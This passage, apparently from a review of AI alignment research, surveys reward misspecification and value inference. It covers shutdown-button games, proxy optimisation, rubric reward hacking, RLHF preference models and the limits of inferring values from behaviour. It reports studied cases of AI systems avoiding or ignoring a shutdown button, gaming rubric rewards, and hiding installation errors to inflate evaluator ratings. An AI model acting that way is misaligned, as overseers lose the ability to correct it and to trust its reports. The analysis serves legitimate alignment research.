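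Better-chosen data can break a correlation. In another test by Ngui and colleagues, the arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. Pushing the arm away from one also pushed it away from the other, and no model learned from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. Ngui and colleagues then kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop. From these edits, a model whose inputs described each object's type and its position relative to the arm learned roughly the right feature. Feature Expansive Reward Learning still could not connect the feature with the laptop, so the better data helped only a model that could represent which object mattered.

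A learner can also ask the person for more information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration depends only on how much she cares about a feature multiplied by how much attention she pays to it, so the robot cannot tell indifference from inattention by watching her demonstrations. It therefore picks out features that vary suspiciously and asks for demonstrations in which she pays attention to them. In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot offers a choice between two movements that differ in the neglected feature. In simulation, focusing the questions in this way beat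 the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

Both methods start from a list of candidate features that a designer or a language model has to supply. The robot can find out that it has neglected the laptop, but it cannot ask about a feature that isn't on the list. Detecting that a feature is missing from the list requires testing how well the whole hypothesis class fits.

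### A sign error that no instruction can correct

The speed-only assistant might still be safe if the traveller could overrule it. Carey built a series of games to show how an error in a machine's reward function can remove its incentive to follow human instructions. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ, and she tells the machine which action to take. The machine treats her instruction as evidence about θ, then takes the action with the higher estimated value.

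In 10% of machines, a programming mistake has changed the minus sign to a plus, and the machine assigns zero probability to this mistake.

| θ | Reward function | Probability | Risky action, by the machine's reward function | Risky action, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Sign error | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | 54 | −50 |

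The human's instruction can only tell the machine about θ. A faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she tells it. In 5% of cases it takes the action when the true value is −50, which isn't in its hypothesis class. Even with the best possible instructions, the game is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05 to the human.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. After the machine chooses the risky action, it reaches a state where the human can tell it to shut down, which has a value of 0. A faulty machine still assigns an expected value of 2 or 54 to continuing, so it ignores her and the game is still a net loss.

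The result changes if the designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order. The human can then tell every machine to take the safe action, and order any machine that reaches the button state to shut down. A correct machine takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky path but shuts down and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This protection disappears if the machine can reach the risky outcome without passing through the button state. A faulty machine has a higher expected reward if it avoids the button, where it would have to obey, so it takes the other route. This restores the 5% chance of losing 50. A large reward for shutting down does not help, because correct machines then shut down too and produce nothing. Carey also considers a shutdown reward equal to the machine's expected reward from carrying on. This works if avoiding the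 button gives the machine slightly less reward than passing through it, but fails if avoidance gives even slightly more, for example because the machine can put the button's parts to another use.

Carey chose these numbers, and even the first game would be worth playing if fewer than about 6% of machines had a sign error. A more general objection is that any method fails if somebody builds it wrongly. Carey accepts that some part of the machine must work, and asks how much. The theorems about deference hold only if the entire prior and reward function are right, whereas a shutdown button should need only one small module to work, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously.

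That would be an improvement, but Carey's games show that a working module is not enough. In the game with the alternative route, the module works as its designers intended, but the machine never triggers it. Carey therefore also requires that, under a wide range of errors, the machine have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Those incentives depend on the reward function, which may itself be wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

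Testing a robot's predictions before trusting it has a similar weakness. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey every order for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and which always performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, the robot's predictions look perfect, and after the trial it performs the bad action indefinitely.

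### Optimising with attributes missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a merely incomplete objective can be as harmful as the definite mistake in Carey's machine, if a machine pursues it far enough. In the paper's model, the human's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. Since C also rises with every attribute, the attributes compete for resources. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

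Their first theorem states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the robot raises the two proxy attributes equally while lowering the other two equally.

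| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting point. An observer who checked midway would conclude that the system was working.

In this example the damage is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded), so a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse than u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to u or below, for any u, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.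 Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

Compactness typically comes from diminishing returns. If utility were instead the sum of two attributes and the constraint capped that sum at 10, the robot could trade one attribute for the other forever while utility stayed at 10.

The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, but uncertainty about the objective would not help if every hypothesis omitted the same attribute, such as well-being. A Bayesian learner maximises an average of its hypothesised objectives, and if none of them depends on well-being, neither does the average. If each objective increases with the attributes it includes, so does the average, and the theorem applies to it even if the posterior is spread widely across the hypotheses.

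Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model covers too few kinds of proxy, since a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that the possible states are bounded and show that, for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every attribute is highest at that state. A restaurant robot that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied.

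This establishes that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and note that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies. Their result does show that a complete list of attributes doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the human to keep updating the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, her best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. If it sacrifices omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy, she can guarantee steady improvement by always building the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most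 utility per unit of resource. The robot must change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and must not interfere with her updates. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Because the human has to know which attributes matter most at each step, updating helps when she cannot specify everything at once, but offers little protection for a value she has not recognised.

Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. Developers often train these models on rubrics, lists of criteria that another model checks and converts into a score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way to answer medical and scientific questions. Strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less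 accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that omit important failures.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar failure to adding up the criteria. The score rose while answers became less appropriate by physicians' criteria that the training had not used. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change this result, but regrouping the existing criteria improved appropriateness without lowering the score. A wrong formula therefore seems to explain at least part of the decline, which is encouraging because a developer can change a formula without discovering a new criterion.

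Leaving an objective out of the hypothesis class sometimes barely affects performance. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that infers the reward of a simulated building's heating controller, then sets the building's insulation and airflow. With the right features, the program scored about −129.6. When the controller's true reward included interactions between rooms that the program's class could not express, it scored between −128.4 and −129.5. It scored −129.9 when three weights were fixed at 1 instead of their true values of 8, 3 and 8. A version that ignored the controller's reactions did worse, scoring −153.2. The three wrong weights did little harm because the controller's behaviour carried little information about those features, and the method gives such features little influence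 on its decisions. However, the scores measure the program's own objective for the building, so they do not show how well the controller's objective would have been met if the program had been optimising for that instead.

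## Wrong models of how feedback reflects value

A learner that misreads the evidence can still infer the wrong values even if its list of objectives is complete, as in the examples of the money-saver and the misleading page. Most work on value inference assumes that people choose deliberately, apart from random mistakes, and usually models this with the same formula.

### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

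For a choice from a set of options C, the Boltzmann-rational model gives option c the probability

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of c under objective θ, β is the person's reliability, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With only two options, a and b, this becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(a) − r(b)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. With β = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other, and 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more.

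Developers of language models use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to score answers so that people's choices are as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common way to train a reward model. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Another popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the same formula without a separate reward model, using scores implied by the language model's own probabilities. Both methods usually produce a single best fit rather than a posterior. With enough data, the best fit is the KL-closest hypothesis, which a Bayesian learner's beliefs also tend to concentrate on.

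*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss function. The approximation assumes that people's mistakes are random, that they chose from the options in the learner's model, that they knew what each option involved, and that all the feedback reflects a single objective.

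### Procrastination mistaken for indifference

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing has a utility of R, minus a tiny amount for each day's delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since she would gain nothing by waiting. Alice cares about the task but leaves it until the ninth day.

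Hyperbolic discounting is one explanation. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + kt, so a cost today feels much larger than the same cost tomorrow. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today then feels worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow feels worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Alice makes the same comparison every morning and waits until the last day, when she works because she can no longer postpone it.

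Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that inferred R from Alice's choices, assuming she was rational apart from an unknown level of random noise. After six days, it was very confident that R was too small to justify the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of R returned almost to its starting value, because it now attributed the whole sequence of choices to a high level of noise. A second learner, which also considered hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that Alice did not care.

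The harm depends on when the learner acts. On day six, an assistant with the first model might cancel the reminders for a paper that Alice badly wants to finish. On day nine, it has only wasted the evidence, though it may also have learned to ignore her future choices because they seem noisy. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two learners.

### Dull work for a distant goal

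The assumed link between value and behaviour can also fail when actions pay off much later. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys dull work will predict 99% of her actions correctly. A learner that infers her actual goal could predict all of them, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that small errors in its model of how the work leads to the goal could push its accuracy below 99%.

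Bayes' rule can then favour the wrong objective. Suppose the hypothesis "enjoys dull work" gives such work a probability of 0.99 every day. Its log-likelihood for the 100 days is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6. Suppose "wants the goal", combined with only a rough model of her plan, gives each day's action a probability of 0.9. Its log-likelihood is 100 ln 0.9, or about −10.5. The evidence favours the wrong objective by about 140 to 1. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the learner will expect her to carry on with the dull work instead of taking it.

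A student preparing for an exam reads differently from one reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right hypothesis about her purpose to predict such details better, but they warn that a deeper model does not always predict better. Linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text essentially as a sequence. The available records may also omit the most informative events. A student's browsing history shows months of course notes but is less likely to show the exam or the internship that followed.

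### Options that the person did not have

A choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger pack infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

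A system that is wrong about which options a person had can even infer the opposite of what they prefer. Suppose the only seats left are on routes with four or five changes, and a traveller who dislikes changing trains takes the route with four. The booking assistant has an old timetable and thinks she could have chosen a route with four changes, two or none. It considers two objectives, equally probable at first, under which each change is worth either −1 or +1 to her. With β = 1, her choice gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, that she enjoys changing trains. If the assistant had known the real options, the same choice would have given odds of 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes it.

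Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of this error in simulated grids, where a robot watched a person walk past patches of lava and inferred what she valued. The person always took the best route available to her. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot got than a robot that knew her real options.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Mean regret |
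|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In this class, the person's route can be the worst of all those the robot considers, as in the example of the changes. In one case, she chose the better of two routes through lava. All the alternatives the robot considered were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she preferred longer routes and more lava.

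The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero when the two arrangements are equally likely. Regret can be negative because a wrong assumption can happen to make the robot more confident in the true objective.

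They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the last class less likely. But assuming too many options causes the peanut mistake. It also causes the mistake in their one experiment with a realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot treated a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal as one she had rejected, and its regret was 0.666. The averages in the table come from randomly drawn sets of options, so they may not reflect the mistakes that designers would make. The easiest error to detect is an assumed set that omits the person's actual choice, because the robot then observes a choice that its model had ruled out. It can then fall back on a safe default.

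### Evaluators who cannot see everything

People who judge a machine's work may be wrong about what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, which looked like grasping.

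*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns from such feedback. The paper assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational about the value they expect given what they saw, while the learner assumes that the evaluators saw everything. In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Success brings the total to 11 and failure to −4. If the assistant suppresses error messages, failure brings the total to −5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

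The evaluator sees only a log. If the driver appears in it but CUDA does not, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the driver (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). The average is −2, better than the −4 for a failure she can see. If the installation succeeds half the time, the policies compare as follows.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | Value inferred from feedback |
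|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, and more feedback of this kind reinforces this. This changes if the evaluator thinks that a silent log conceals a failure with probability above 5/6, but suspicion can also teach the assistant the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and she believes that silence means a hidden failure with probability 0.9. Stopping is worth 1, but to her it looks worth −4.4. The assistant learns to attempt the installation and log the result, because this is worth −2.5 and looks no worse than that to her.

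Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the evaluator's observations depend only on what happened, at least one must occur whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy.

They also tested a learner that knew exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log. Standard RLHF failed in all four of their test cases, and this learner found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The evaluator's feedback therefore reveals only the average value of these two outcomes, and a learner can fit all the feedback while giving a very high value to success with error messages suppressed. Even with the right observation model, the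 feedback can't identify the value of each outcome.

Nobody could list an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a realistic task, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. They assume that a piece of work's value is a weighted sum of its features, and that the evaluator scores it by the features she thinks it has. In one of their examples, she rates pieces of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and misses a security flaw in one piece. If no other piece has a security flaw, her ratings are compatible with any weight on security flaws, including a positive one.

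Adding a piece whose flaw she does notice solves the problem if the learner knows which flaw she missed. Suppose validity is worth 5 to her and a security flaw −8. She gives 5 to the valid piece with the unnoticed flaw and −3 to an otherwise identical piece with the noticed flaw, and the difference gives the correct weight of −8. A learner that assumes she noticed both flaws treats the two pieces as identical despite their different scores. If it minimises squared error and has learned the other weights from other pieces, it estimates the flaw's weight as −4, half the correct value.

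Designers will rarely know exactly what an evaluator noticed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the evaluator's feedback fits only one answer within that broader model, the answer is correct. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and usually more. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal representations of large neural networks, which may already encode the features that people care about, but they have not tested this.

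### Raters with different reasons

Reward models usually pool the judgements of many people. The aim might be to learn the average value of each answer. A reward model can represent that average, but whether it learns the average depends on what can be inferred from the pooled comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not available to the learner, such as who gave a rating or which instructions they followed.

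Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could tell students about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, who would rather read something useful to them. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But if all users choose the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without it, and the reward model scores that answer higher.

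Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in this way ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here the Borda count of an option is the average probability that raters prefer it to another option:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ P(a over b)

The sum runs over all options b in the set A, and |A| is the number of options. The result assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. Borda count measures how often people prefer an option, but largely ignores how strongly. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do in elections.

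Pooling does not harm the ranking if hidden context only adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are. Their proof assumes that each rater always picks the option they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model, because strong preferences then produce more consistent choices. With β = 1, almost all the low-income students and 27% of the others would choose the grant information. Its overall share would rise from 20% to about 42%, which is closer to its true worth but still too low to give it the higher score.

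*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that paired comparisons cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Even then, someone has to decide how much weight to give each type. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that DPO does not avoid this decision, even though it dispenses with the reward model.

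Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for this problem in a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the data given to the reward models did not include which criterion the raters used. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

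| Training data | Gave the harmful answer a higher score | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring uses a model that estimates a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, and ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions penalises it. The distributions also help detect hidden context. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

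### When no score fits the comparisons

Sometimes no set of scores fits people's choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, in which raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because b would have to score higher than d, d higher than c, and c higher than b.

The fitted scores can then be misleading about whole groups of answers. The paper compares answers a and b with answers c and d, weighting each by how often the language model produces it. The average log odds favour the first group because b beats d by a wide margin, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the first group a lower average score. This seems to be because the fit depends on how often answers win, and the first group wins only about 48% of its weighted comparisons with the second.

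DPO can fail even when Bradley–Terry describes people's choices perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the true scores may not be among those a language model can imply. DPO then finds the closest available scores, which depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The resulting model can reverse people's preferences, or earn less reward on average than before training. Because the error comes from a hypothesis class that lacks the true scores, a better model of how people choose would not remove it.

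### Better predictions of feedback

Choosing between reward models by how well they predict new feedback favors models that reproduce people's mistakes. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure looks like −2 to the evaluator and a logged one looks like −4, so with β = 1 she prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. A reward model that has learned the inferred values predicts exactly this rate, while one that has learned the true values, −5 and −4, predicts 27%. A developer who keeps the model that predicts her feedback better will therefore choose the first one, which rewards hiding failures.

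Feedback on language models can be misread in similar ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong, so a reward model can predict their ratings better by rewarding confidence too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a preference label does not show which qualities of an answer led the rater to prefer it. Reward models have to infer those qualities from patterns across similar examples, and they tend to pick up superficial patterns.

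*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats RLHF as multiplying the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward, and finds that this can amplify the effects of a misaligned reward. Suppose confident but wrong answers make up 10% of a model's outputs and receive a reward 2 points higher than the rest. If the factor is the exponential of the reward, they make up about 45% of outputs after training. Testing the reward on outputs sampled before training would therefore understate how often the error occurs afterwards.

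More varied data helps when two hypotheses predict different choices in some possible situation, but sometimes they predict the same choice in every situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably end his addiction, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a very wide range of situations. Yet most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments, because they know something about addiction that cannot be learned from his choices.

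Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to connect the two tasks by predicting only the choices people make after careful reflection, for example after taking expert advice or trying out the options. These choices may be a better guide to what people value, but the learner needs a rule for which choices count as reflective. That rule is part of the observation model, and predicting those choices well would not show that the rule is right.

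## Inferring values and biases together

Any fixed account of how people choose will be wrong about someone, so the natural fix is to learn that account from data, along with the person's values. The learner considers pairs of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure that turns a person's values into choices, including all her biases. Her policy π is the choice she makes in every possible situation. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy.

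Values and biases are hard to infer together because behaviour reveals only their combined effect. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. To prove this, they chose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

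### One policy, four explanations

Suppose a traveller books the slow, cheap train on her laptop and the fast, expensive one on her phone, where the app lists fast trains first. She wants to save money, but on her phone she takes the first option.

| Planner | What she values | Best bookings for her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks what she values more | Slow trains when on her laptop, fast trains when on her phone | Slow on laptop, fast on phone |
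| Anti-rational: picks what she values less | Fast trains when on her laptop, slow trains when on her phone | Fast on laptop, slow on phone |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed habit | Both trains equally | Either train |
| Careful on her laptop, takes the first option on her phone | Saving money | Slow on both |

All four explanations predict every booking correctly, so no number of bookings can distinguish between them. The first three kinds of explanation can be constructed for any behaviour. For example, she is perfectly rational under a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

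The possible harm is large. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits can generate π with one short extra instruction, "apply p to R", so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The first three explanations add very little to π, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

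The intended explanation must also specify which choices are mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this takes much more information. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to specify the size of every such effect. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within the same person over time, so this information does not seem to follow from the policy.

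Mindermann and Armstrong show that measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't solve it either, because the habit explanation has the simplest possible reward function and the first two explanations have very simple planners.

That the intended pair is complex remains a conjecture. One could object that a brain produces behaviour by pursuing values in a biased way, so the shortest program for π may already contain the intended planner and reward function. The intended pair would then be about as simple as any other. Mindermann and Armstrong consider the long failure to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour to be evidence against this objection, but not proof.

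Even if the reply is right, the negated pair (−p, −R) is almost as simple as the intended pair (p, R), since writing the two minus signs takes only a few bits. Because −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, the minus signs cancel and both pairs yield the same behaviour. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, as under a universal prior, ten bits would favour the intended pair by about 1,000 to 1. The negated pair can therefore be much less probable despite its similar complexity, which makes it less of a problem. However, the number of bits depends on the programming language, and some languages would favour the negated pair.

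### The other premises

In the theorem, a planner is any function from reward functions to policies, and the conclusion depends largely on this premise. If the assistant considered only rational planners, it would rule out the last three explanations in the table, including the correct one.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the whole policy. This makes the result stronger, since a learner with less data is no better off. Asking the traveller what she wants does not solve the problem by itself, because her answers are part of the policy the learner already knows.

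A third premise is that the learner observes only behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him to win. Observing the decision procedure can therefore distinguish motives that lead to the same action. But the learner must know that some quantity in her head represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

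### What counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* reaches a similar conclusion informally. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

The difficulty arises because we want a machine to do better than the person it learns from. A perfect model of the traveller would book the fast train on her phone, just as she does. To improve on her choices, the assistant needs a model of her errors, which determines which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". We can't use predictive accuracy to choose it, because a model can predict her behaviour perfectly however it divides that behaviour between values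 and errors.

Christiano allows that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. More cognitive science might help, or it might show that the question of what people value has no well-defined answer. Under a principled account, the brain might turn out to optimise reproductive success, which is not what value inference is meant to find.

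### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observed behaviour could supply them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people attribute preferences to one another in order to satisfy them, whereas predicting behaviour doesn't require separating values from biases well.

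One normative assumption is a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a set of possible reward functions from several imperfect demonstrators, given a declared bound on how far each falls short of the best policy. In the traveller's case, such a bound would exclude the anti-rational explanation, under which she always makes the worst choice, but keep the rational and indifferent ones, under which she makes no mistakes. A bound that was too strict would also exclude the correct explanation, because she does choose badly on her phone.

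Psychology can supply more detail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who search a little, act and then plan again. A learner with this model can recognise a person's goal even when they fail to reach it. Merker and colleagues' robot, which asks about neglected features, fits a single reward function to all of a person's demonstrations but separate attention levels to those before and after its request. This assumes that the request changes the person's attention but not their values.

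### An attempt to learn biases from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can discover by itself. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving through 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. Six had no random noise: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these.

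Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model the planner and assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption was not enough to identify the rewards, because an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards also fits every task. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the rest. In the other, it knew no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

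They measured what fraction of the maximum reward a machine would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. They also measured how often the learner correctly predicted the demonstrator's actions in grids with the same rewards but different walls. The figures below are averages over all twelve demonstrators.

| Planner | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
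| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learned jointly, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learned jointly, with no such start | 2.6% | 69.1% |

The last learner predicted actions best but was almost useless at inferring rewards, as expected from the impossibility result. Prediction accuracy was modest for all the learners, partly because several actions are often equally good. A more powerful network would probably predict actions better, but it would still lack the assumption needed to infer rewards.

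The two successful learners gained less than they appear to in the table. The optimality assumption failed mainly with noisy demonstrators, and the Boltzmann-rationality assumption did worse with noise-free ones. A designer who knew only which demonstrators were noisy, and chose the matching assumption for each, would have averaged 85.7%. Joint learning barely improved on that, and the better of the two methods needed thousands of tasks with known rewards, which nobody has for real people.

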